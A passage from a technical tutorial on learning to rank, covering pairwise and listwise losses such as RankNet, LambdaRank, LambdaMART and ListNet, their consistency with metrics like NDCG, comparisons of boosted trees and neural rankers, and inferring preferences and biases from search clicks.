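Training on pairs also loses some of the information in the grades. RankNet's usual target is 1 whether the two grades are 4 and 0 or 1 and 0. Freund and colleagues let the trainer weight each pair separately, which can restore some of this information. A query whose candidates all have the same grade produces no pairs, so it contributes nothing, even if the grade shows they are all bad. The pairs also leave out position in the list. LambdaRank corrects this by multiplying each pair's gradient by the size of the change in NDCG from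 swapping the two items.

### The area under the ROC curve

When items are only relevant or irrelevant, counting misordered pairs is equivalent to computing the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of classifiers. The curve plots the share of relevant items found against the share of irrelevant items passed at each step down the ranked list. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with a tie counting as half. In the running example, if only A is relevant, the AUC is 0.5 because the ranker puts A above C but below B. If A and B are both relevant, the AUC is 1.

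The share of misordered pairs is therefore 1 minus the AUC when there are no ties. The hinge and exponential losses are at least 1 for every misordered pair, so their average over pairs can't be lower than this share. The same is true of the logistic loss divided by log 2. Reducing these losses lowers an upper bound on the share of misordered pairs, although the bound can be loose. In the example, when only A is relevant, half the pairs are misordered, but the average exponential loss is 1.54.

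Pairwise training targets the AUC within each context. An AUC pooled over all contexts also compares items from different contexts, whose scores need not be comparable. Suppose the relevant and irrelevant items score 12 and 11 for one query and 1 and 0 for another. The AUC is 1 for each query but only 0.75 when all four items are pooled, because the relevant item with a score of 1 ranks below the irrelevant one with a score of 11.

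A model can reach a high AUC without being trained on a pairwise loss. Rudin and Schapire (2009) proved in *Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost* that AdaBoost, which classifies items one at a time, and the pairwise method RankBoost eventually do equally well on the training set, both at classification and at ranking relevant items above irrelevant ones.

### When pairing helps

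Early experiments favoured pairwise losses. On 2,834 test queries, Burges and colleagues' linear version of RankNet had an NDCG of 0.477 over the top 15 results, with a margin of error of about 0.01. PRank, a linear method that learns from one document at a time, scored 0.412, and RankProp, which uses squared error with adjusted targets, scored 0.460. Freund and colleagues found that RankBoost clearly beat regression and nearest-neighbour methods at recommending films. But the methods also differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of using pairs.

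Later comparisons of pointwise and pairwise training gave mixed results. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, cite work in which pairwise training improved mathematical reasoning and the ranking of speech quality, but also experiments on Atari games in which neither approach was consistently better. They examined the question more directly by studying data with $N_x$ contexts and $N_a$ items in each, where every item $a$ in context $x$ has a noisy numerical reward $r$, such as a rating. A pointwise method could use these rewards directly, so pairing is optional.

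They compared two estimators for a scoring function $f$. Value regression (VR) is pointwise and minimises the average of $(f(x,a)-r)^2$. Value difference regression (VDR) compares items $j$ and $k$ from the same context and minimises the average of

$$\bigl[(f(x,a_j)-f(x,a_k))-(r_j-r_k)\bigr]^2.$$

VDR uses the size of each difference in reward, while RankNet usually sets the target to 1 regardless of size. VDR is equivalent to subtracting each context's average error from its individual errors before squaring them, so it can be computed without listing every pair. Success is measured by regret, the average reward lost by picking the item with the highest predicted score instead of the best one.

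The analysis assumes that the true reward is $f^*(x,a)+b^*(x)$, where $f^*$ is a function the model can learn and $b^*$ is an arbitrary function of the context alone. VDR subtracts two rewards from the same context, which cancels $b^*(x)$. VR has to fit $b^*(x)$ too, and if the model can't represent it, this can distort the estimate of $f^*(x,a)$, which determines the ranking.

Suppose people rate answers to two prompts, and each extra paragraph adds one point to an answer's rating. The first prompt is easy, and its answers of 1 and 2 paragraphs are rated 5 and 6. The second is hard, and its answers of 3 and 4 paragraphs are rated 3 and 4. A straight line fitted to all four ratings slopes down by 0.6 points per paragraph, so VR would score the shorter answer higher for both prompts. Within each prompt, the longer answer is rated one point higher, so VDR gives the correct slope of +1.

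Lee and colleagues proved upper bounds on the error of both methods. When the model is chosen from a finite set of functions, only VR's bound includes a misspecification term, the error of the best function in the set, which does not shrink with more data. Another term, which depends on the overall scale of the rewards, shrinks only with the number of contexts for VR but with the total number of rated items for VDR. With 800 prompts and 512 answers to each, this term is 512 times smaller for VDR, apart from constants. Lee and colleagues also constructed a case in which VR has constant regret while VDR has zero regret with probability approaching 1 as contexts are added.

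But for linear models, neither method is always better. VDR learns only from differences within a context, which can be uninformative. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, there is a single context, and the model's score is an unknown number multiplied by a feature. The feature is 2 for a small share $p$ of the items and 1 for the rest. VR can estimate the unknown number from every item, but VDR can use only pairs with one item of each kind, which make up $2p(1-p)$ of all pairs, or about 2% if $p$ is 0.01. VDR's estimate therefore has a higher variance. VR has this advantage only if its assumption about the level of the rewards is correct, because adding a constant to every reward would bias its estimate.

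Lee and colleagues tested this tradeoff in a simulation with 200 contexts and 8 sampled items each. The true reward depended on one item feature. The simulation varied how often items in a context differed in that feature and how much the reward's level varied between contexts. When the level did not vary, VR had lower regret in all eight simulated problems whenever informative comparisons were available but not guaranteed. When the less common feature value appeared 2% of the time, VR's advantage was only 0.004. With the largest variation in level, VDR was ahead by 0.249. But when the less common value never appeared, VDR had nothing to learn from and did far worse than VR at every setting.

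They then tried a real task, using 1,000 prompts and 1,000 responses to each from a small Llama model. Three existing reward models scored the responses. Linear models trained by VR and VDR on 800 of the prompts then chose responses to the other 200. With at least 64 scored responses per training prompt, VDR had significantly lower regret than VR for all three reward models. With 512, its regret was lower by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. The experiment does not show whether cancelling the context term caused the improvement, and the scores came from models, not people.

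In a third experiment, on competition mathematics, a binary-preference version of VDR guided a search to the right answer on 16 of 100 problems, compared with 15 for VR. With a small neural network instead of a linear model, the figures were 13 and 10. These results are weak evidence that VDR is better, because the differences are small and each method had only one search run.

The theory covers squared losses, and Lee and colleagues leave the logistic loss for future work. The theory also does not apply where people only made comparisons, because then there are no rewards for VR to fit. For numerical ratings, the practical choice is to test both losses. In the simulation, Lee and colleagues trained on mixtures of the two and chose the mixture with the lowest VDR loss on held-out contexts. They held out whole contexts, so no test item shared a context with the training data. The chosen mixture's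 regret was close to that of the better method whenever the data included some informative comparisons.

### Common faults

A common mistake is to pair items from different contexts, for example by comparing every item in a training batch with every other. Freund and colleagues liken this to comparing apples with oranges when the only known preferences are among apples or among oranges. The training loss may fall steadily while accuracy within each query barely improves, because the ranker is learning which queries tend to have high grades. A simple test is to add a different random constant to each query's scores. If the loss changes, some pairs contain items from different queries.

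Another fault is that contexts with many pairs dominate training. If the candidates fall evenly into five grades, a query with 10 candidates produces 40 pairs and one with 1,000 produces 400,000. Joachims's ranking SVM sums the slack over all pairs, so the larger query contributes 10,000 times as many terms, even though both queries count equally in average NDCG. When this happens, accuracy is high over all pairs but much lower when averaged over queries, and it is worst on queries with few candidates. The usual remedy is to divide each context's loss by its number of pairs, as Lee and colleagues do. A context with one pair then has as much influence as one with thousands, so a wrong label there does more damage.

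Ties cause trouble when the training code has to label one of the tied items as preferred. If the code always picks the item listed first, and the file is in the order of an old ranker, the new ranker will learn to copy the old one. If the code picks at random, the ranker can't predict the labels, so its accuracy on the tied pairs stays near 50% and its average loss on them can't fall much below 0.693, the loss for equal scores. In the earlier example of 20 results spread evenly over five grades, 30 of the 190 pairs are tied, so the average loss over all pairs would stay above about 0.11 even if the loss on every other pair were zero.

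It is better to leave tied pairs out or give them a target of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. Burges and colleagues tried both on artificial data and found little difference. With 5,000 training items, pairwise accuracy was 69.0% without ties and 68.8% with them, even though including them added a fifth more pairs. Leaving ties out is probably the better default for coarse grades, since results with the same grade can differ in quality, and a target of 0.5 would teach the ranker to ignore the difference.

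## Weighting the loss toward the top of the list

A pairwise loss ignores position, so reducing it can make the first page worse, as an example from Burges shows. His numbers correspond to a list with two relevant documents, at positions 1 and 15. The lower one has 13 irrelevant documents above it, so 13 pairs are in the wrong order. If the upper document moves down to position 4 and the lower one moves up to position 10, they have three and eight irrelevant documents above them, respectively. The number of misordered pairs falls to 11, but someone who reads only the first three results now finds nothing relevant. Reciprocal rank drops from 1 to 0.25, and NDCG from 0.766 to 0.441.

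NDCG registers the damage but can't guide training directly, because its slope is always either zero or undefined.

### LambdaRank

LambdaRank avoids this problem because training never needs the value of the loss. It needs only the push on each score. LambdaRank sorts the documents by their current scores, takes RankNet's push for each pair, and multiplies it by the amount NDCG would change if the two documents swapped positions. For a document $i$ that should rank above $j$, with grades $y$ and current positions $r$,

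$$\text{push}_{ij}=\frac{|\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}|}{1+e^{s_i-s_j}},\qquad |\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}|=\frac{|2^{y_i}-2^{y_j}|}{\text{best possible DCG}}\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+r_j)}\right|.$$

In the running example, the ranker puts the documents in the order B, A, C when the correct order is A, B, C.

| Pair | RankNet's push | Swap weight | LambdaRank's push |
|---|---|---|---|
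| A over B | 0.731 | 0.203 | 0.149 |
| A over C | 0.269 | 0.108 | 0.029 |
| B over C | 0.119 | 0.138 | 0.016 |

The pair A, B now supplies 84% of the upward push on A, compared with 73% under RankNet. The pair B, C has a larger weight than the pair A, C, even though A and C are further apart in grade, because B is currently ranked first.

The effect is greater in Burges's longer list. If all the scores are nearly equal, RankNet pushes the two relevant documents up equally hard, while LambdaRank pushes the one at position 1 about six times as hard as the one at position 15. LambdaRank also gives 64 times as much weight to the lower document's pair with the irrelevant document at position 2 as to its pair with the one at position 14.

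Burges notes that the same method works for other metrics if the weight is the change in that metric. *LambdaRankIC* (2026), for example, uses the change in a rank correlation from finance. Reciprocal rank is a poor choice because swapping two documents below the first relevant one does not change it. According to its *Learning to Rank* guide, XGBoost leaves out reciprocal rank because too few pairs would contribute to training.

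Burges and his colleagues tested whether this method maximises NDCG by moving a trained model's parameters slightly in random directions and measuring average NDCG over many queries. With enough queries, the small jumps in NDCG merge into a smooth curve. If NDCG falls in all of 459 random directions, one can be 99% confident that at most 1% of directions would improve it. The trained models passed such tests, which suggests a local maximum but does not rule out a better model elsewhere.

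### LambdaMART

LambdaMART uses the same pushes to build a ranker from regression trees. A regression tree divides items by thresholds on their features, such as whether a page's BM25 score exceeds 12, and gives the same number to every item that ends up in the same leaf. The ranker's score for an item is the sum of its numbers from several hundred trees. Training adds one tree at a time:

1. Start with a score of zero for every document, or with the scores of an existing ranker.
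2. Sort each query's documents by their current scores and calculate the total push on each document.
3. Fit a tree that predicts these pushes from the features, using the documents of all queries together.
4. Give each leaf a value equal to the sum of its documents' pushes divided by the sum of their curvatures, which measure how quickly the pushes change as the scores change.
5. Multiply the leaf values by a small learning rate, add them to the scores, and go back to step 2.

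For a pair with swap weight $|\Delta|$ and wrong-order probability $\rho$, the push is $|\Delta|\rho$ and the curvature is $|\Delta|\rho(1-\rho)$. Suppose the next tree in the running example separates A from B and C. A's leaf has a total push of 0.178 and a total curvature of 0.061, so its value is 2.90. The other leaf has a total push of −0.178 and a total curvature of 0.090, so its value is −1.97. With a learning rate of 0.1, the scores of A, B and C change from 1, 2 and 0 to 1.29, 1.80 and −0.20. This almost halves B's lead over A, and one or two more trees should put A first.

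A leaf can contain documents from thousands of queries, so a new tree may worsen the rankings for some queries as long as it improves the total across all queries. Burges contrasts this with LambdaRank's neural networks, which update all their parameters after each query.

Trees suit the features that search systems typically use. A tree only checks whether a feature is above a threshold, so it makes no difference whether the feature runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to a million. *LinkRank* (2026), which matches bug reports to the code changes that fixed them, uses LambdaMART partly because it can combine text-matching scores, dates and file information without much rescaling.

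LambdaMART needs each query's whole list to calculate positions, so splitting one query's documents between machines during training changes the swap weights. XGBoost's guide says a few split queries do little harm, but splitting every query would be disastrous.

### LambdaLoss

For years no one knew what loss LambdaRank was minimising. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, supplied one by treating the ranked list $\pi$ as a hidden variable:

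$$\ell(y,s)=-\log\sum_{\pi}P(y\mid s,\pi)\,P(\pi\mid s).$$

To obtain LambdaRank, they give all the probability to the list sorted by the current scores and raise each pair's Bradley–Terry probability to the power of its swap weight. The loss then becomes

$$\sum_{y_i>y_j}|\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}|\log\bigl(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\bigr).$$

Training alternates between sorting the list, which sets the weights, and changing the scores to reduce this weighted loss. Wang and colleagues identify this procedure as expectation–maximisation, a standard method that converges to a local minimum.

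But this loss can rise when the ranking improves. Suppose training has brought A and B to the same score, 1.5, while C scores 0. When A overtakes B, NDCG rises from 0.797 to 1, but the weighted loss also rises, from 0.190 to 0.231, because A moves into first position and its pair with C gets nearly four times the weight. NDCG on held-out queries is therefore a more reliable measure of progress than the training loss.

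Wang and colleagues also showed that LambdaRank's loss is only a loose bound on the shortfall in NDCG. They derived a tighter one by replacing the difference between the two positions' discounts with

$$\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+d)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(2+d)}\right|,\qquad d=|r_i-r_j|.$$

This weighting depends only on how far apart the two documents are in the ranking, so a pair at positions 14 and 15 counts as much as a pair at 1 and 2. In the experiments, the emphasis on the top came from a cutoff that dropped every pair with both documents below fifth place.

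The tighter bound did not always give a better ranker. On Web30K, a Microsoft web search collection, it raised NDCG at five positions from 0.441 to 0.449 in RankLib, an older software library. In LightGBM, a newer one, it lowered NDCG from 0.507 to 0.501 because it overfit. With LambdaMART's settings, it reached 0.987 on the training queries, while LambdaMART reached 0.642. A mixture of the two losses did best, at 0.512. Changing the library made much more difference than changing the loss, largely because the LightGBM models used bigger trees.

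### Listwise losses: ListNet and ListMLE

ListNet, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2007, compares two probability distributions over the items in a list. One comes from the grades and the other from the scores. A distribution over all possible orders would be too large to compute, so the practical version considers only which item comes first. Its loss is the softmax cross-entropy

$$L=-\sum_i p_i\log q_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}},\quad q_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

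The push on each score is $p_i-q_i$, the target probability minus the predicted one. In the running example, the targets for A, B and C are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the predicted probabilities are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. A therefore gets a push of +0.420, B gets −0.420, and C gets none. Recommenders with millions of items estimate the sum in $q_i$ from a sample of items.

ListMLE uses the probability of a complete order under the Plackett–Luce model. This model picks the first item with the softmax probabilities above, removes it, picks the second from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. For an order $\pi$ of $n$ items,

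$$P(\pi\mid s)=\prod_{r=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s_{\pi_r}}}{\sum_{t=r}^{n}e^{s_{\pi_t}}}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the correct order. In the example, the model picks A first with probability 0.245 and then picks B over C with probability 0.881. The product is 0.216, and the loss is 1.535.

Hager and de Rijke (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Supervised Learning to Rank*, point out that ListMLE is hard to use with grades because results with the same grade can go in any order. If 20 results fall evenly into five grades, nearly 8 million orders are correct, and the training code has to choose one or average over several.

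With only two items, Plackett–Luce has one real choice to make, and ListMLE becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\log\bigl(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\bigr),$$

which is RankNet's logistic loss. Softmax cross-entropy gives the same formula if the preferred item has a target of 1. ListNet's targets are softer. For grades of 1 and 0, the target is 0.731, so the result is RankNet's loss for a split vote.

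With longer lists the losses differ, and a listwise loss does not necessarily give more weight to the top of the list. The table compares two rankers. Each gives the three documents scores of 2, 1 and 0 but swaps one neighbouring pair.

| Loss | Top pair swapped (B, A, C) | Bottom pair swapped (A, C, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − NDCG | 0.203 | 0.036 |
| RankNet | 1.753 | 1.753 |
| LambdaRank's weighted loss | 0.318 | 0.178 |
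| ListNet (softmax) | 1.253 | 0.987 |
| ListMLE | 1.535 | 1.721 |

LambdaRank and ListNet penalise the mistake at the top of the list more than the one at the bottom, as NDCG does. RankNet penalises both equally, and ListMLE penalises the one at the bottom more.

### Does minimising the loss optimise the metric?

A loss is consistent with a metric if minimising the loss also optimises the metric, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to produce any scores. *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) studies this for a weighted count of misordered pairs. When preferences can conflict in any way, finding the best order is NP-hard, so a loss that is easy to minimise can't be consistent unless P = NP. The paper also proves that the usual convex pairwise losses, including the hinge and logistic losses, can fail even when the preferences are largely coherent.

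Proportions from their paper show how this happens with the logistic loss. Suppose that of every 100 comparisons, 25 put X above Y, 1 puts Y above Z, 50 put X above Z and 24 put Z above X. The order X, Y, Z contradicts 24 comparisons, the fewest any order can. But the logistic loss is lowest when X, Y and Z score about 0.79, −2.47 and 0, which puts Z above Y. This happens because Y lost every comparison with X while Z won about a third of its comparisons with X, and this indirect evidence outweighs the single comparison between Y and Z.

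The resulting order contradicts one more judgement in 100 than the right order does. With only 100 judgements, it would even be sensible to trust the indirect evidence over a single vote, so the result is a mistake only if the proportions are exact. Duchi and colleagues proposed a different loss, which in this case ranks items by wins minus losses. The scores are 51, −24 and −27, which give the right order. This loss also did better than conventional losses in their recommendation experiment. *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* replied that the negative result might not be conclusive, because it depends on assumptions about the preferences.

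The answer also depends on the metric. Calauzènes and colleagues proved in 2012 that no convex loss is consistent with average precision or expected reciprocal rank, two other measures that emphasise the top of the list. DCG is easier because the best order sorts documents by their expected gain, so even a pointwise loss can be consistent with it if the loss has the right target. Suppose assessors always give one document grade 2, while another gets grade 3 half the time and grade 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average grade, 2 against 1.5, but the second has the higher expected gain, 3.5 against 3. Squared error therefore gives the right order when the model is fitted to the gains, but not when it is fitted to the grades.

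*On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods* (Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang, 2011) found that making listwise losses consistent with NDCG improved results on real data, and that a new loss suggested by the theory did even better. *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (Bruch, 2019) proposed a variant of softmax cross-entropy that is convex and, under common conditions, consistent with NDCG.

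In practice, the theory is most useful for choosing targets, such as gains instead of raw grades. It is less useful for predicting which loss will work best on a few thousand queries, where overfitting can cancel the advantage of a tighter bound. Choosing a loss still requires comparing the candidates on held-out queries.

### Comparing the losses on the same model

XGBoost's guide says it is "still up for debate" whether weighting pairs by a metric works better than leaving them unweighted. The library's default changed from RankNet's loss to the NDCG-weighted one in version 2.0. Jagerman, Qin and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest test in *On Optimizing Top-K Metrics for Neural Ranking Models*. They trained the same neural network with different losses, adjusting only the learning rate. The table gives NDCG at five positions on three public web search collections.

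| Loss | Web30K | Istella | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet | 0.454 | 0.648 | 0.698 |
| Softmax | 0.467 | 0.667 | 0.706 |
| LambdaRank | 0.469 | 0.676 | 0.701 |
| LambdaRank, cutoff at 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 0.695 |
| LambdaLoss | 0.471 | 0.676 | 0.708 |
| LambdaLoss, corrected cutoff at 1 | 0.474 | 0.679 | 0.707 |

Weighting RankNet's pairs by the change in NDCG helped on all three collections, most on Istella and least on Yahoo. List length may explain the difference, because a long list of mostly irrelevant documents has many pairs whose order barely affects the top. According to *Learning to Rank when Grades Matter* (2023), Istella has 316 documents per query on average, 96% of them with the lowest grade, while Yahoo has 24 per query.

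Putting even more weight on the top of the list can reduce the gain. With a cutoff at the first position, LambdaRank gives zero weight to every pair that does not include the current top document. In a list of 119 documents, the Web30K average, only 118 of the 7,021 pairs remain. This cutoff removed most of the gain on Istella and all of it on the other two collections. Jagerman and colleagues corrected the LambdaLoss weights for pairs below the cutoff instead of setting them to zero, and this version did best on two of the three collections.

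Similarly, for a large data set, XGBoost's guide recommends matching the loss to the target metric and building pairs around the top documents, going slightly deeper than the positions that matter. For a small one, it recommends using the NDCG-weighted or RankNet loss on pairs sampled from the whole list, so that enough pairs contribute.

### Boosted trees and neural networks

After LambdaMART won Yahoo's 2010 contest, boosted trees became the standard for numerical features. The winning entry combined several rankers, so the contest did not show how much the trees, the swap weights or the combination each contributed.

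In 2021 Zhen Qin and colleagues at Google found that most of the recently published neural rankers performed much worse than the best boosted trees. Several papers had missed this because they compared their networks with a weak implementation of LambdaMART. Qin and colleagues built networks that roughly matched the trees by transforming the features and improving the architecture. Hager and de Rijke concluded in 2023 that neural networks were starting to catch up, and advised against using RankLib's inferior version of LambdaMART.

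Lutz, Wilm and Duwe (2025), in *Industry Insights from Comparing Deep Learning and GBDT Models for E-Commerce Learning-to-Rank*, compared several neural networks with a LightGBM LambdaMART model of 400 trees, the production ranker at the German online retailer OTTO. They trained on 43 million records of shoppers' clicks and orders. All the networks had a higher NDCG than the production ranker for clicks, but none did for orders. The researchers chose one of the simplest networks, which turns the shopper's context and each product into lists of numbers and multiplies them together to get a score. Trained with softmax cross-entropy, it raised NDCG for clicks by 4.3% and left NDCG for orders unchanged.

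They then split live users between the two rankers for eight weeks. The network increased clicks by 1.86% and revenue by 0.56%, both statistically significant, while unit sales stayed about the same. The network cost more to train and run, but Lutz and colleagues considered this negligible compared with the gain. The network learned its own representations of product text and categories, so the result does not show that networks are better on purely numerical features. A more elaborate transformer network did significantly worse on orders, contrary to some earlier studies.

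Researchers still use LambdaMART and are trying to improve on it. *LURE-RAG* (2026) uses it as a lightweight way to re-sort documents before passing them to a language model, and *EvoRank* (2026) uses a language model to search for improvements to LambdaMART's gradient function. *Metric-agnostic Learning-to-Rank via Boosting and Rank Approximation* (2026) reports that SoftRankGBM, which trains boosted trees on a smooth approximation of the ranks, beat every LambdaMART implementation tested on two benchmark collections, although LightGBM's version trained faster.

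LambdaMART is probably still the best first choice for a few hundred numerical features and several thousand graded queries. A neural network becomes more attractive with millions of logged interactions, or when the ranker has to learn from raw text.

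## Reading preferences from clicks

OTTO's rankers learned from millions of clicks and orders, but a click is harder to interpret than a grade because people choose only among the few results they look at. Joachims illustrates the problem with figures from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. LASER used three ranking methods that people judged to be substantially different in quality. Over about 1,400 queries, the clicked results had nearly the same average position under all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04, with margins of error of about 1). If every click had marked a good result, the better methods should have had clicks nearer the top. Users seem to have scanned the first few links and clicked the most promising ones, however good or bad those were.

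### Turning clicks into pairs

Joachims's solution is to treat a click as a comparison with the results that the user passed over. His rule is that a clicked result beats every unclicked result above it. Suppose a search returns five results and the user clicks results 1, 3 and 5. The rule gives three pairs:

- 3 beats 2
- 5 beats 2
- 5 beats 4

The click on result 1 produces no preference pair because nothing is above it. The rule also can't order results 1, 3 and 5 relative to each other, since the user clicked all of them. The log has to store the whole list as the user saw it, because the less preferred result in every pair is one the user didn't click.

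As a side effect, every pair reverses the current order of its two results. A click on the top result suggests that the ranking was right, but it adds no training pairs. In the example, reversing the whole list would satisfy all three pairs, even though it would put result 1, which the user clicked, at the bottom. If the old ranker's position is one of the features, the new ranker could fit the training pairs perfectly by giving that feature a negative weight.

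To prevent this, Joachims added 50 pairs for each clicked result, placing it above other candidates chosen at random. No user had made these comparisons, but he expected most of them to hold in an ideal ranking. They also kept the new ranker fairly close to the original ones. The three clicks in the example would add 150 such pairs to the three real ones, so the number of added pairs strongly affects how much the clicks can change the ranking.

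He tested the method on Striver, a search engine that merged the results of Google and four competitors. About 20 researchers and students in Dortmund used it, and he trained a ranker on data from 260 of their queries. In a live test that mixed the ranker's results with Google's, users clicked more of the ranker's results on 29 queries, more of Google's on 13, and equally many of each or none on the other 46. Because the ranker used Google's rankings as features, the test shows that clicks can adapt existing rankings to a small group, but not that they can replace other evidence.

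### Where people look before they click

Joachims's rule assumes that people saw the results they skipped. *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) checked this by tracking users' eyes as they searched, and *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) gave a fuller account. Cornell students used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The first phase produced usable eye data from 29 students and the second from 16. In the second phase, some students got Google's normal results, some got the top two swapped, and some got the whole page in reverse order. None of them suspected any manipulation.

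In the first phase, students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first much more. They paid much less attention to results below about the sixth, which they usually had to scroll to see. They mostly read from top to bottom but skipped some results. Before clicking result 5, they had looked at result 4 in 64% of cases, result 3 in 82%, result 2 in 64% and result 1 in 55%. The eye tracker missed some looks, so the true figures may be higher. Even so, a pair such as "5 beats 2" will sometimes include a result the user never saw.

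Reversing the results moved the average position of a click from 2.66 to 4.03, and students also looked further down the page. This shows that they responded to the quality of the results. But position also had a large effect. If students had clicked the same results wherever they appeared, the average on a page of ten would have moved to about 8.3.

### Agreement with explicit judgements

Joachims and colleagues tested several rules for inferring preferences from clicks against explicit judgements. Judges ordered the results by how promising their summaries looked, and in the study's second phase they also judged the pages themselves. The table gives the share of click pairs that matched a judge's preference, excluding ties. The example pairs assume the user clicked results 1, 3 and 5 in that order.

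| Rule | Pairs in the example | Summaries, first phase | Summaries, reversed lists | Pages, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A click beats every skipped result above | 3>2, 5>2, 5>4 | 80.8% | 83.0% | 78.2% |
| The last click beats every skipped result above | 5>2, 5>4 | 83.1% | 84.6% | 80.9% |
| A click beats a skipped result directly above | 3>2, 5>4 | 82.3% | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| A click beats an unclicked result directly below | 1>2, 3>4 | 84.1% | 70.0% | 67.4% |
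| A later click beats an earlier one | 3>1, 5>1, 5>3 | 67.2% | 28.6% | 64.3% |

Joachims's original rule was right about 80% of the time, even when the list was reversed. Two judges agreed with each other only a little more often, 89.5% of the time on summaries in the first phase and 86.4% on pages. Using only the last click seems slightly better. In the first phase, the pairs that this version drops were right only 67.1% of the time, and dropping them reduced the pairs per query from 1.37 to 1.18.

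The fourth rule scored highest in the first phase, but that score is misleading because the rule's pairs always agree with the order on the page. Google's order was usually good, so a user who blindly clicked the first result every time would still have produced pairs that were 62.4% correct. The rule did worse on reversed lists but still beat chance.

These results come from a small group of students who often used search engines. The margin of error for the original rule is about 4 points in the first phase and 7 on reversed lists, so the small differences among the first three rules are not a strong reason to prefer one over the others.

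### Biases in clicks

Position bias is users' tendency to click higher-placed items more, regardless of quality, because they are more likely to look at them. Selection bias arises because the system shows only some items. An item that never appears can't get a click, and collecting more clicks on the same lists won't show whether it is good.

Trust bias is the tendency to click a higher result because the search engine put it there, even after seeing a better one below. When the top two results were swapped and students clicked exactly one of them, they chose the more relevant one in 15 of 16 cases if it was first, but in only 7 of 17 if it was second. Across the normal and swapped lists, when judges considered the two equally relevant, students clicked only the first 20 times and only the second 4 times. Joachims and colleagues attribute this to trust in Google. But students in the first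 phase had looked at result 2 before only 57% of their clicks on result 1, so part of the effect may come from some students stopping at the first result that seemed good enough.

The quality of neighbouring results also affects clicks, an effect Joachims and colleagues call quality-of-context bias. When judges ranked the results from best to worst, the ones that students clicked had an average rank of 2.10 in normal lists and 2.45 in reversed ones. Students clicked less relevant results when the list was worse, so a click in a poor list is weaker evidence of quality.

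Presentation bias comes from how a result looks. *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010) describes live tests in which Google researchers measured how bold words in titles and summaries affected click rates. If eye-catching results get extra clicks, a ranker trained on those clicks may learn to favour attractive titles over useful pages.

The original click rule counters position and trust bias by creating a pair only when the user went against the displayed order. It doesn't correct for the effects of presentation, and it can't compare items that the system didn't show. Radlinski and Joachims (2006) instead made a simple change to how results are presented and proved that, under reasonable assumptions, the resulting preferences are free of presentation bias, their term for the effect of position. For instance, if two neighbouring results appear in either order equally often, neither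 has an advantage from its position.

### The position-based and cascade models

A click model is a formula for the probability of a click, which makes it possible to estimate relevance from click counts. The position-based model, as Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, define it, multiplies two probabilities:

$$P(\text{click}\mid q,d,k)=\theta_k\,\zeta_{q,d}.$$

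Here $\theta_k$ is the probability that the user examines position $k$, and $\zeta_{q,d}$ is the probability that they find item $d$ attractive for query $q$ after examining it. The second factor is usually called relevance, although it reflects the item as it appears in the list.

Suppose users always examine position 1 but examine position 3 in only a third of searches. An item with relevance 0.3 at position 1 gets 30 clicks per 100 searches, while an item with relevance 0.6 at position 3 gets 20. Dividing each click rate by the examination probability recovers the true relevances, which is the idea behind inverse propensity scoring.

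The log does not record examination, so a click rate of 20% at position 3 could mean an examination probability of 1/3 and a relevance of 0.6, or 2/3 and 0.3. Clicks alone can't separate these cases if items never change position. The model also gives a position the same examination probability in every list, regardless of the query or the items above it. Someone looking for a particular company's homepage probably reads the list differently from someone comparing treatments for a disease.

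In the cascade model, the user reads from the top, clicks the first result that seems worthwhile, and leaves. If $\zeta_j$ is the relevance of the result at position $j$,

$$P(\text{click at }k)=\zeta_k\prod_{j<k}(1-\zeta_j).$$

The product is the probability that the user rejected everything above position $k$. Suppose the second result has relevance 0.5. If the first has relevance 0.6, the user clicks the second with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the first has relevance 0.1 instead, that probability rises to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The position-based model with an examination probability of 0.5 at position 2 gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in both cases. The eye-tracking study supports the cascade model on this point, since students looked further down when the top results were worse.

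Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, compared explanations of position bias by reordering results on a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. They tested four hypotheses and a simple logistic regression. Neither a steady decline in attention down the list nor a group of users who click the top result indiscriminately explained the data well. The cascade model explained the clicks best, but only for the early positions.

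The cascade model's main weakness is that it allows only one click per search, so the example with clicks on results 1, 3 and 5 has a probability of zero under the model. It also assumes that users examine every result above a click, which the eye-tracking data contradict, and that anyone who leaves without clicking has read the whole list. Later models relax these assumptions by letting the probability of continuing depend on earlier clicks and on whether the user was satisfied with them.

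### Viewing time, quick returns and abandonment

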